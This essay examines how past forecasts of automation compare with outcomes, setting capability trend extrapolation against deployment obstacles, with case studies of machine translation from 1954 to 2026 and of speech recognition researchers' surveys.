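# Capability Trends and Deployment Obstacles in Past Forecasts of Automation

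## Two kinds of forecast and how to score them

Since the 1950s, scientists, company heads and journalists have predicted when machines would translate, take dictation, clean houses, drive cars and fly aircraft. Many of these forecasts are now resolved, meaning that the predicted date has passed or the event has happened, so anyone can check how accurate they were. Some forecasters started from what machines could do and how fast they were improving. Others started from what stands between a working machine and its everyday use, such as roads, regulators, staff training and unexpected events. Knowing which group came closer, and why, can help us judge the dates that people now give for advanced AI.

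Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists shows the difference between predicting what AI can do and predicting how it will be deployed. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in Fortune, he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years on, radiologists are "thriving", writes Joshua Gans, who was in the room. Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which concerned a skill, from his advice to stop training people. The advice made sense only if hospitals would adopt the technology quickly and then need fewer doctors, and Hinton gave no separate argument for that. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, explains in Knowable Magazine that even a program that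 beats a skilled radiologist on average will make some mistakes that a human would not, so a radiologist still has to check its decisions.

### Forecasting from capability

Capability extrapolation means forecasting from a trend in what machines can do, such as error rates, demonstrations or scores on standard tests. Its most mechanical form, compute extrapolation, reads the date off the falling price of computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computing a task needs, looks up how much a fixed sum buys today, and counts the doublings in between:

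date = today + doubling time × log₂(computing needed ÷ computing available)

Suppose a task needs 100,000 times the computing that $1,000 buys now, or about 16.6 doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every 24 months, the wait is 33 years; at 18 months it is 25 years, and at 12 months a little under 17. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) found all three rates in the history of computing since the Second World War, and by this kind of reasoning he predicted cheap computers with the power of a human brain in the 2020s. Grace (2015) notes that by 2009 he was allowing another 20 to 30 years, seemingly because he thought the fall in prices had slowed.

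If the estimate of the computing needed is ten times too low, the forecast date shifts by only 3.3 doublings, or five years at the 18-month rate. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to every doubling in the gap. The larger risk is that the formula predicts only when the hardware will be cheap enough, and a forecaster must still judge whether the machine will then do the task. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, make this point about Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. They distinguish "grind", where hard work and resources reliably bring the goal closer, from "insight", where progress depends on a new idea whose arrival can't be scheduled. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers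 were good enough and that AI lacked some theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If he was right, price trends could not be used to predict when AI would succeed.

The same arithmetic works on a measure of performance. In 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Tesla about a claim by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that its cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human within the year. According to Engadget's *Tesla told the California DMV Elon Musk exaggerated Full Self-Driving timeline*, the department's memo put the requirement for higher levels of automation at one or two million miles per driver interaction. A hypothetical car that needs its driver every 1,000 miles is about ten doublings short of a million. If the interval doubles every year, the car gets there in ten years, and if it doubles every three months, in two and a half. Both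 dates assume that the rate will hold over a range where no one has measured it and where the remaining failures are those that earlier fixes missed.

A demonstration is less useful to a forecaster than an error rate tracked over time, because one success doesn't show how fast a system is improving. Forecasters have still extrapolated from successes. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, the organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers were this optimistic because they had long experience of turning complicated problems into simple working models, and language and abstraction looked to them like similar problems.

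Company targets need a separate label. They look like capability extrapolations, but a target also sets a pace for engineers and gives customers and investors something to wait for, so it may be a promise with no inference behind it. Tesla's dates are hard to classify. According to a memo described in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021), the company told the DMV that Musk was extrapolating from rates of improvement, which would make his date an inference. The memo also recorded that CJ Moore, a director of Tesla's driver-assistance software, thought a Musk tweet did not match "engineering reality". Electrek (2022) reports that in a later lawsuit Tesla called self-driving a long-term "aspirational goal" and argued that the complaint identified no specific timeline the company had promised. Investors brought another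 suit and lost on appeal. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing were "clearly opinions", and that the investors had not adequately alleged that he disbelieved them. That ruling does not show that his dates were good forecasts.

### Forecasting from obstacles

An integration bottleneck is anything other than a machine's skill that delays its use: infrastructure, certification, liability, staffing, cost or redesigned work. Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, reviewed forecasts of driverless passenger cars in the United States and found most of these obstacles there. The earliest plans put much of the equipment into the highway, and public bodies would have had to fund it over many years. Cars that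 carry their own equipment still need proper lane markings. Certification, an authority's formal approval of a system for a given purpose, depends on evidence rather than construction, and evidence about rare accidents takes a great deal of driving to collect, however good the car already is.

Contingency handling means coping with rare or unforeseen situations, whether the machine does so alone or with help from people standing by. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere confirms the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up, waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service. The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions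 Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that Waymo did not have enough people on duty to answer the requests.

People often put a third view under the same heading, that the task itself is too hard for machines. Its best-known advocate was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1965 compared AI research to alchemy. He argued that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, and that people recognise objects through unconscious processes and a grasp of context that programs lacked. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and note that he had no background in AI.

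Dreyfus and the forecasters who point to infrastructure or certification all say "not soon", but Dreyfus expects no convincing demonstration because the task is too hard, while the others expect a demonstration followed by a long wait. A machine that shows the skill and then sits unused for twenty years therefore counts against Dreyfus and in favour of the integration bottleneck, although both predicted that nothing would be deployed. Contingency handling can be either kind of obstacle. A car that cannot cope with a dark traffic light lacks a skill, but once its operator hires people to handle such cases, deployment depends on whether the service can cover their wages.

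### Capability date plus lag

A simple model holds both families of argument:

deployment date = capability date + deployment lag

Deployment here means routine use for real customers or real work, not trials, and the deployment lag is the number of years between a convincing demonstration and routine use. Forecasters can estimate the demonstration date by extrapolating capability trends and the lag by studying obstacles. Tesla's lawyers made the same distinction when they cited the company's early warning, quoted by Electrek, of a "significant time gap" before regulators approved true self-driving. Anyone who gives the capability date as the date of everyday use assumes a lag of zero, usually without saying so. *Realistic Timing Estimates for Automated Vehicle Implementation*, a report from the US Transportation Research Board, also observes that most of the literature on the effects of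 driverless cars assumes they will come to dominate transport, and that relatively little research supports this assumption.

The length of the lag depends on how the steps overlap. Suppose a machine shows the skill in 2030, approval takes three years, building sites and equipment takes five, and staffing takes two.

| How the steps run | Lag | Deployment | Lag if build-out takes 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
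| One after another | 10 years | 2040 | 7.5 years |
| Approval, then build-out and staffing together | 8 years | 2038 | 5.5 years |
| All together | 5 years | 2035 | 3 years |

When steps run in sequence, their durations add up, but when they run in parallel, the total is only as long as the longest step. Two forecasters who agree on every obstacle and its duration can therefore differ by five years. Which remedies help also depends on whether the steps run in sequence or in parallel. Halving a three-year approval saves a year and a half in sequence but nothing in parallel, because build-out still takes five years.

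The model's main weakness is that its two terms are not independent. Better machines can remove an obstacle, as when sensors inside the car took over work that planners once assigned to the highway. Trials that a regulator demands also produce data that improve the machine. Work on approval or build-out may begin before the skill is complete, which shortens the lag. Alternatively, investors may refuse to pay for any of that work until they see a demonstration. Agrawal and colleagues doubt that anyone can accurately forecast dates for driverless cars without understanding how such factors interact.

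### Milestones and signed error

A forecast can only be scored against a specific event, and the "arrival" of a technology can mean several different events. Agrawal and colleagues sorted forecasts by whether they concerned technological capability, commercial availability or market share. A slightly finer division has four milestones: a demonstration, the first paid service, service in many places, and majority use, when the machine does most of the relevant work.

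Signed error is the year an event happened minus the year forecast, so a positive number means the forecast was too early. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a certain machine would "arrive" by 2010. Engineers demonstrated it in 2008 (−2), the first paid service opened in 2013 (+3), and service reached many places in 2021 (+11). Most people were still not using it by the end of 2026, so the error for majority use is at least +17 and still growing. The forecaster was slightly too pessimistic about the skill and far too optimistic about its spread, and people who disagree about the forecast could each cite the error that supports their view. Hinton's remark has the same ambiguity. When a forecast gives a range, as his did, both ends should be scored.

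The signed error in a deployment forecast can also be split between the model's two terms, the capability date and the lag. Suppose the capability arrived in 2012 and deployment in 2022. A forecaster who expected the capability in 2010 and no lag would be twelve years early on deployment, two years from misjudging the technology and ten from ignoring the obstacles. A forecaster who expected the capability in 2018 and a four-year lag would get the deployment date right, but only because two six-year errors cancelled out. Scoring deployment dates alone would rank the second forecaster higher, even though the first predicted the capability date more accurately.

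### Hazards of scoring

The terms in a forecast can change meaning before its target date. "Self-driving car" once meant, as Brooks describes it, a car with no driver on board and no remote driver, and people pictured a family owning one. It now usually means a taxi service. Scientific American similarly objects that drivers must constantly supervise cars sold as "full self-driving". The meaning of "flying car" has changed more. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 review of his own forecasts, Brooks (2026) points out that the term used to cover vehicles that could both drive and fly, and now covers electric aircraft without wheels. The fairest practice is to score a forecast by what the forecaster meant when writing it, and to add a second score where a looser meaning has taken over. Brooks did something similar when he counted taxis with remote assistance as driverless,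 which made his own forecast easier to refute.

Systematic collection gives a fairer picture of past forecasts than memory does, because forecasts that quietly came true rarely become anecdotes. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after meeting the view that the field had a history of repeated over-hype. A list of famous failures would support that view whatever the full record showed. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that researchers had gathered by searching the literature, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Such collections can also reveal advances that came earlier than forecast. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts with outcomes. It shows that machines wrote simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, five years earlier than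 forecast, but could still not fold laundry as well as the best humans, which was forecast for about 2021.

Money and reputation also bias forecast dates. In the review by Agrawal and colleagues, private companies gave more optimistic dates than public bodies and researchers did, and people with a financial stake in driverless cars may play down the difficulties. Sceptics have interests as well. Brooks has founded robot companies, and he compares one of them favourably with Waymo when judging Waymo's progress. He also scores his own predictions. He does this publicly and gives his reasons, which is more than most forecasters do, but he still has a stake in the result. Armstrong and colleagues report that volunteers who scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions found them surprisingly good, but that Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

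A no-earlier-than forecast gives only a lower bound on the date, so it has no signed error. "Not before 2028" is equally correct whether the event happens in 2029 or 2129, and only an earlier arrival can refute it. Brooks, who favours this form, now thinks his forecasts for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he still expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. Such a forecast deserves credit if others at the time were naming earlier dates, because it then ruled out something people believed, but it deserves little for accuracy about when the event happens. Adding an upper bound fixes this. Brooks did so for bans on human-driven cars in part of a major city, giving a span from 2027 to 2031, and he now thinks they may not come by 2031.

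## Machine translation from 1954 to 2026

### The 1954 demonstration and its forecast

On 7 January 1954 a computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English while scientists, government officials and reporters watched. IBM had built the system with linguists from Georgetown University. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine printed a translation every six or seven seconds. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the system had a dictionary of 250 words and six rules.

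Each dictionary entry had numbered tags, and the rules acted on them. The Russian preposition *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". Its tag made the program check the tag on the word before. If that word was *nauka* ("science"), the program chose "of" and printed "science of". Other rules swapped two words, dropped a word or inserted one.

The linguists also chose the sentences. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, lists 65, some of them variants of one another. Most come from organic chemistry and use one of a few verbs. For example, "Iron is obtained out of ore" and "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil" use the same verb. The dictionary and rules only had to cover these sentences, so the demonstration could not show how well the system would translate others.

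At the 1954 demonstration, Leon Dostert, the Georgetown professor behind the project, said that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. He predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". People often remember this as a promise to solve translation within three to five years, but his forecast was more careful. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a purpose-built translating machine in three to five years. Dostert also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He was extrapolating capability from a single data point, the demonstration, to 80 times its vocabulary with about 17 times its rules.

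### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Funding and staffing for machine translation then grew. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full time at the end of 1958, compared with perhaps three in 1952. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was a logician whom MIT had appointed to the field's first research post in 1951. He visited almost all the major American groups in late 1958 and concluded that early progress had misled them, because they had solved many problems but only the easiest ones.

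Bar-Hillel (1960) makes his main argument in an appendix to *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, where he asks how a machine would translate one line of a children's story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel supposes that "pen" means either a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. A translator into most languages has to choose between these meanings, and every competent reader immediately picks the playpen.

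The neighbouring words don't determine which meaning of "pen" is correct. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but "pen" means a writing pen in the first and a playpen in the second. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a program could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and a computer doesn't know that.

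Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He thought this meant supplying it with "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The facts that people know are in a sense infinite, because people infer new ones as needed. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs can infer that it holds more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

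Bar-Hillel also explained why progress looked faster than it was. If each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence has two English renderings on average, the sentence has tens of thousands of possible translations. A program that settles all but four words, and leaves three renderings for each of those, cuts the number to 3⁴, or 81. The program seems to have done almost all the work, but a reader still can't use the result. He thought that the remaining fifth of the job would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and that a few per cent could never be done.

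From this he concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". He was more hopeful about machines working with a post-editor, a person who corrects the output, and thought commercial centres using this method had a serious chance within a few years. He wanted the machine to leave doubtful words open for the editor, because a program that always printed its best guess would produce smooth text and readers would not notice its errors.

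Bar-Hillel was right that translating his sentence requires knowledge about boxes and playpens, but he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write that knowledge down. Today's language models learn enough of it from very large amounts of text to translate the sentence correctly.

### ALPAC counts the cost

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, on behalf of the three US agencies that funded machine translation research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The resulting Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published *Language and Machines* in 1966. Whereas Bar-Hillel had doubted the technology's capability, ALPAC made a mainly economic case against it. The committee also saw no immediate prospect of a machine that could translate general scientific text unaided.

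The US Air Force ran the largest machine translation service, which translated about 100,000 Russian words a day and had people correct the output. It cost $36 per 1,000 words, against $40 for the Air Force's own translators and $33 for contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that hired specialists to translate at home, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The $36 did not include the price of the equipment, so cheaper computers would not have closed the gap. Correcting the output and laying out the pages made up about 70% of the cost, or some $25 per 1,000 words, more than JPRS charged for the whole job. The Air Force service was also slow, taking 109 days for an average document, while JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days.

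A separate study tested how well people could read the results. The figures show how much worse readers did than with a human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | −10% | −21% | −29% |
| Physics, post-edited | −3% | −11% | −13% |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | −16% | −21% | −25% |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | −5% | −11% | −23% |

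ALPAC printed samples from four systems, one of which translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The committee remarked that the sentences from 1954 read better than the output from ten years later. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that this comparison was unfair because the later systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them.

The committee also based its economic case on demand. It estimated that the United States spent about $22 million a year on translation, and it found more translators than work. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The committee saw no reason for the government to spend heavily on mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry". By ALPAC's count, agencies had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years,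 though Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate for American research on machine translation itself.

Substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, though ALPAC was only part of the cause. Projects at Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962, and Georgetown's funding had run out in 1963, while the University of Texas continued its work until 1975. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the government's need to read Russian, when international business was already creating a much larger demand for translation.

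Victor Yngve of MIT, one of the researchers the committee consulted, could not say when fully automatic translation would become possible, because it depended on knowledge that nobody yet had. If it did become possible, he expected falling computer costs to make it economical.

### Weather bulletins

Machine translation had its first lasting success with an easier kind of text, weather forecasts, which are repetitive and use few words. A translator at the Canadian government's weather section suggested that they might suit a machine. The University of Montreal received the contract in May 1975 and delivered a first version a year later, and the system, METEO, went into daily use on 25 May 1977. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982), an insider's account, reports that the section had 18,000 words a day to translate into French. It sent about 11,000 of them to METEO, which translated around 80%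 without human help, or roughly half of the section's work.

METEO rejected any sentence that contained an unknown word or a construction outside its grammar, without offering partial or alternative versions, and a translator then translated that sentence from scratch. This was close to what Bar-Hillel had asked for, a machine that gives no translation when it cannot give a reliable one. Computing cost three or four Canadian cents a word. The translation section extended its French service to the whole country without hiring anyone. Few translators had previously stayed in the job for more than six months, but they began to stay for years.

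The deployment lag was about one year, but the system was hard to extend. Thouin wrote that extending it to cover rarer cases no longer seemed worth the money. The Montreal group went on to aircraft maintenance manuals, which use far richer language, and that project ended in 1981 without reaching routine use.

### Free services and the claim of parity

In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put a free translator, Babel Fish, on the web. Google launched its own service in 2006, using statistics drawn from large collections of human translations. Bar-Hillel had warned in his survey against too much faith in statistics. By 2016 more than 500 million people used Google Translate, and it processed over 100 billion words a day. Much of the output was poor, but people used it to get the gist of text they would never have paid anyone to translate.

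In September 2016 Google switched to a neural network, which learns to map whole sentences from one language to another. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) reported that it made 60% fewer errors on average than the previous system, as judged by people comparing isolated, simple sentences. Google used it for all Chinese-to-English translation from the day it announced the system, so there was no deployment lag in this case.

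In 2018 a Microsoft team claimed human parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al.). The team had bilingual crowd workers score translations of single sentences from news stories on a scale of 0 to 100, and found no statistically significant difference between its best systems and professional translators.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, repeated the comparison with professional translators as judges. Each judge saw a human and a machine translation side by side, sometimes of a single sentence and sometimes of a whole article, and chose the better one. The first two rows of the table cover accuracy, and the last two cover how well the English reads.

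| What the judges saw | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The judges had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they rated single sentences for accuracy, which agrees with Microsoft's result. They preferred the human version when they read whole articles, because they could see names that changed spelling or pronouns that referred to the wrong person. The 2018 systems translated one sentence at a time, so they could not have kept names and pronouns consistent across an article.

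### Quality in 2024–2026

The best systems have since outranked the human translations that researchers compare them with. In WMT, an annual contest, many systems translate the same texts, and trained annotators mark the errors in both the systems' translations and a human one. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiles the rankings. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it came second of 15 entries from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth of 19.

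Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the passages in these human translations had at least one error, so a system that beats them has not necessarily beaten an excellent translator. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is a call to stop evaluating on easy test sets.

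Everyday text is harder to translate. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) checked the team's previous translation model on 5,000 real-world samples and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of the outputs. In 21%, the model had left something out or added something. The new model makes such omissions or additions 74% less often, in between 5% and 6% of outputs, and mistranslates in 43% fewer samples. The average score for translating between English and 64 less widely used languages rose from 68 to 93 out of 100. Other language models assigned these scores, but human judges are not fully reliable either. When ten professional annotators picked the better of two translations, they agreed with the experts' final verdict only 55% of the time on average.

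People and machines together may still translate best. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge ranked machine output corrected by people first among all entries, with an average rank of 1.3, and put human translation from scratch in the middle, at 13.3. The paper offers another possible explanation, that the judge prefers text that stays close to the original's structure.

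### Where people still check the translation

People could use machine translation casually without anyone's permission. Someone who pastes a foreign web page into a free service chooses to take the risk, usually loses little if a sentence is wrong, and would otherwise have had no translation. A hospital or court that uses machine translation makes that choice for someone else. A patient who receives discharge instructions in Spanish often can't read the English original, and so can't catch the fluent errors that Bar-Hillel worried about.

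A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services requires health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Because the first draft can still be machine-translated, the rule preserves post-editing jobs more than translation jobs.

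In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal court in Kansas reached a similar position without a rule about software. A state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car, and the translation used a verb that more naturally means "look for". The judge held that the driver had not validly consented and excluded the drugs found in the search. Publishers have a different reason to keep translators, since the wording is part of what they sell.

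Translators have kept many of their jobs, but their market has weakened. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for interpreters and translators at $59,440 in May 2024, above the median for all workers, and projected employment growth of about 2% over the following decade. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translator jobs grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster. It estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023, in an occupation of roughly 75,000. The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed translators in early 2024. Of those who responded, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely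 to answer.

### Scoring the forecasts

Dostert did not say what would count as "an accomplished fact", so the table scores his forecast under several readings of the phrase. Each score is based on the first routine service that fits the reading.

| Forecast | Date implied | Event | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important fields | 1957–59 | Air Force service with post-editors, 1964 | +5 to +7 |
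| The same, without human correction | 1957–59 | METEO, one field and one direction, 1977 | +18 to +20 |
| The same, general text in several languages | 1957–59 | Free web translation, rough quality, 1997 | +38 to +40 |
| Hurd, 1954: purpose-built machine | 1957–59 | IBM's Air Force translator in full operation, 1964 | +5 to +7 |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: high quality without people, never | None | Systems outrank human versions at WMT, 2024 | Wrong, but no date to score |
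| Bar-Hillel, 1960: centres with post-editors soon | "Near future" | Air Force service, 1964 | Came true, but cost more than contractors |
| ALPAC, 1966: no useful machine translation in prospect | No end date | METEO, 1977 | Held for 11 years |

The first row is the most favorable to Dostert, but he might have rejected it because he wanted a system whose output needed no more than stylistic revision. If he meant professional-quality translation, his forecast was off by more than 60 years.

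Bar-Hillel's standard was the work of an average qualified translator, not perfection, so the 2024 rankings count against his claim that machine translation of that quality was unattainable "altogether". His weaker claim, that it would not come in the foreseeable future, was right for half a century. This no-earlier-than forecast deserves credit because one of the Georgetown groups was then claiming the goal was near.

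Yngve gave no date, so his forecast has no signed error, but he got the order of events right. The price of computing fell for decades while machine translation stayed poor, and once neural systems could do the work, cost was not an obstacle to deploying them.

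## Speech recognition and the researchers' own forecasts

Forecasts about speech recognition are better documented than those about machine translation, most of which came from one person on one occasion. Speech recognition researchers answered many of the same questions five times over 24 years.

### The five surveys

In December 1997, at the specialist workshop ASRU, the speech researcher Roger Moore gave attendees twelve statements about the future and asked them to write the year in which each would become true, or an X for "never". He repeated the survey in 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021, adding statements until there were thirty. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) combines the results. Some statements concern a machine's skill, such as matching a human transcriber, and others concern what people do with it, such as booking flights by voice.

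The workshop's organisers decided not to publish the 1997 results because the answers were surprisingly negative and they worried about how funding agencies would react. The figures appeared only in 2005, in Moore's *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*. Researchers have reasons to sound hopeful in public, so an anonymous survey probably gives a better idea of what they believed. Only four of the 2003 respondents agreed to be named alongside their answers.

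The table covers the original twelve statements, which appeared in every survey.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median date | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years ahead | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| "Never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |

If the researchers had kept to their 1997 dates, the median would have been seven years ahead in 2003 and one year ahead in 2009. Instead, the median date moved 18 years later between 1997 and 2009. One 1997 respondent answered every question with "in 10 years" and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. The trend reversed in 2015, which Moore and Marxer suggest was due to Apple's launch of the voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

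Medians are safer than averages here because a few people gave absurd dates, such as the year 10000. Moore's 2005 paper reports that the average date for automatic television captions fell from 2031 to 2018 between the first two surveys. That change came almost entirely from one answer of 3001 in 1997, not from growing confidence. About 75 people gave a date, and without that answer their average would also have been about 2018. The median moved slightly later, from 2010 to 2012.

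The published tables also seem to contain a misprint. They give the 1997 median for captions as 2010 but list it as three years ahead instead of thirteen. The 2021 figures need more caution because there were only 21 respondents, so a "never" share of 5% is one person. Those who replied may also have been unusually hopeful.

### Matching a human transcriber

The next table shows the median date for six statements, with the share answering "never" in brackets. The last three first appeared in the 2003 survey.

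| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equals the average human transcriber's | 2020 (9%) | 2030 (19%) | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Television captions are automatic and pervasive | 2010 (8%) | 2012 (8%) | 2020 (13%) | 2023 (5%) | 2025 (0%) |
| Booking flights by voice over the phone is the norm | 2007 (5%) | 2010 (14%) | 2022 (37%) | 2032 (41%) | 2030 (5%) |
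| Most text is created by speech recognition | – | 2100 (47%) | Never (56%) | 2050 (21%) | 2050 (5%) |
| Translating telephones connect people without a shared language | – | 2030 (6%) | 2040 (11%) | 2035 (0%) | 2034 (0%) |
| Most systems have abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040 (41%) | 2033 (29%) | 2025 (9%) | 2025 (0%) |

Researchers measure accuracy by word error rate. They compare the machine's transcript with a careful human one, the reference, and count the differences:

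word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words in the reference

If someone says "the box was in the pen" and the program writes "a box it was in pen", it has replaced one word, added one and left one out. Three errors in six spoken words give a word error rate of 50%. Every word counts equally, so losing "not" from a medical note raises the rate no more than losing "the". The rate also depends heavily on the recording, so Sonix's *Automatic speech recognition* warns that accuracy figures from different companies are rarely comparable.

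Testers measure human transcription errors by having several transcribers agree on a reference and then comparing a new transcriber's work with it. According to KDnuggets' *The Evolution of Speech Recognition Metrics* (2022), the new transcriber typically gets about 5% of words wrong, so a machine needs a similar error rate to claim human parity.

In a piece that Econlib discussed in May 2010, the writer Robert Fortner argued that the accuracy of speech recognition had "flat-lined in 2001". In 2011 Microsoft used deep neural networks on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, and cut the error rate by a third, to 18.5%. Moore's timeline of the field, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, records a rate of 8% on conversational speech by May 2015. Microsoft reported 5.9% on Switchboard in October 2016 and claimed parity with professional transcribers. IBM reached 5.5%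 in March 2017 but found that careful transcribers had an error rate of only 5.1%, which Microsoft matched in August.

Extrapolating the error rate would have predicted this well. The rate fell from 18.5% to 8% in 45 months, halving about every 37 months. At that pace it would reach 5% in another 25 months, in June 2017. The tests behind these figures may not have been identical, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the researchers who answered the survey in late 2015 had the same numbers, and their median forecast was 2030. In January 2016, Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said that speech recognition would reach parity within three years, but that "understanding is a different story".

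In 2021, four years after Microsoft's claim, respondents also answered 2030, so most of them evidently did not think the claim had settled the question. Their doubt was reasonable, because Switchboard speakers are Americans talking on the phone, and a system can do well on their speech and badly elsewhere. Beaver argues in *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?* that speech recognition had not reached parity in real applications, especially for non-native speakers.

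Later tests used harder recordings. In January 2025 the University of Zurich reported that the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper, one of two recognisers tested, did better than people at recognising English speech in noise. A slightly less favourable manuscript, summarised in Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise*, rates modern systems as anywhere from normal to mildly impaired compared with human listeners. People who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, while Whisper was more likely to complete the sentence with something wrong, so a reader might not notice the error. The Zurich researchers also said that considerable challenges remained in almost all languages other than English.

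On the strictest reading, machines still do not match human transcribers for every speaker and language. Even so, the 1997 median forecast of 2020 looks much better than the forecasts of 2030 and 2035 that the same community made later, with more evidence.

### Moore's own extrapolations

Moore also tried to forecast accuracy from trends. In 1977 he had proposed a measure called the human equivalent noise ratio. Testers add noise to a recording until a human listener gets as many words wrong as the machine does, and the amount of noise shows how far behind the machine is. Using this measure, he estimated that recognisers improved by 0.7 decibels a year on a new task but only 0.2 decibels a year overall. A machine that started 20 decibels behind would catch up in about 29 years at the faster rate and 100 at the slower one, so a forecast based on a single new task would have been far more optimistic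 than one based on the whole field.

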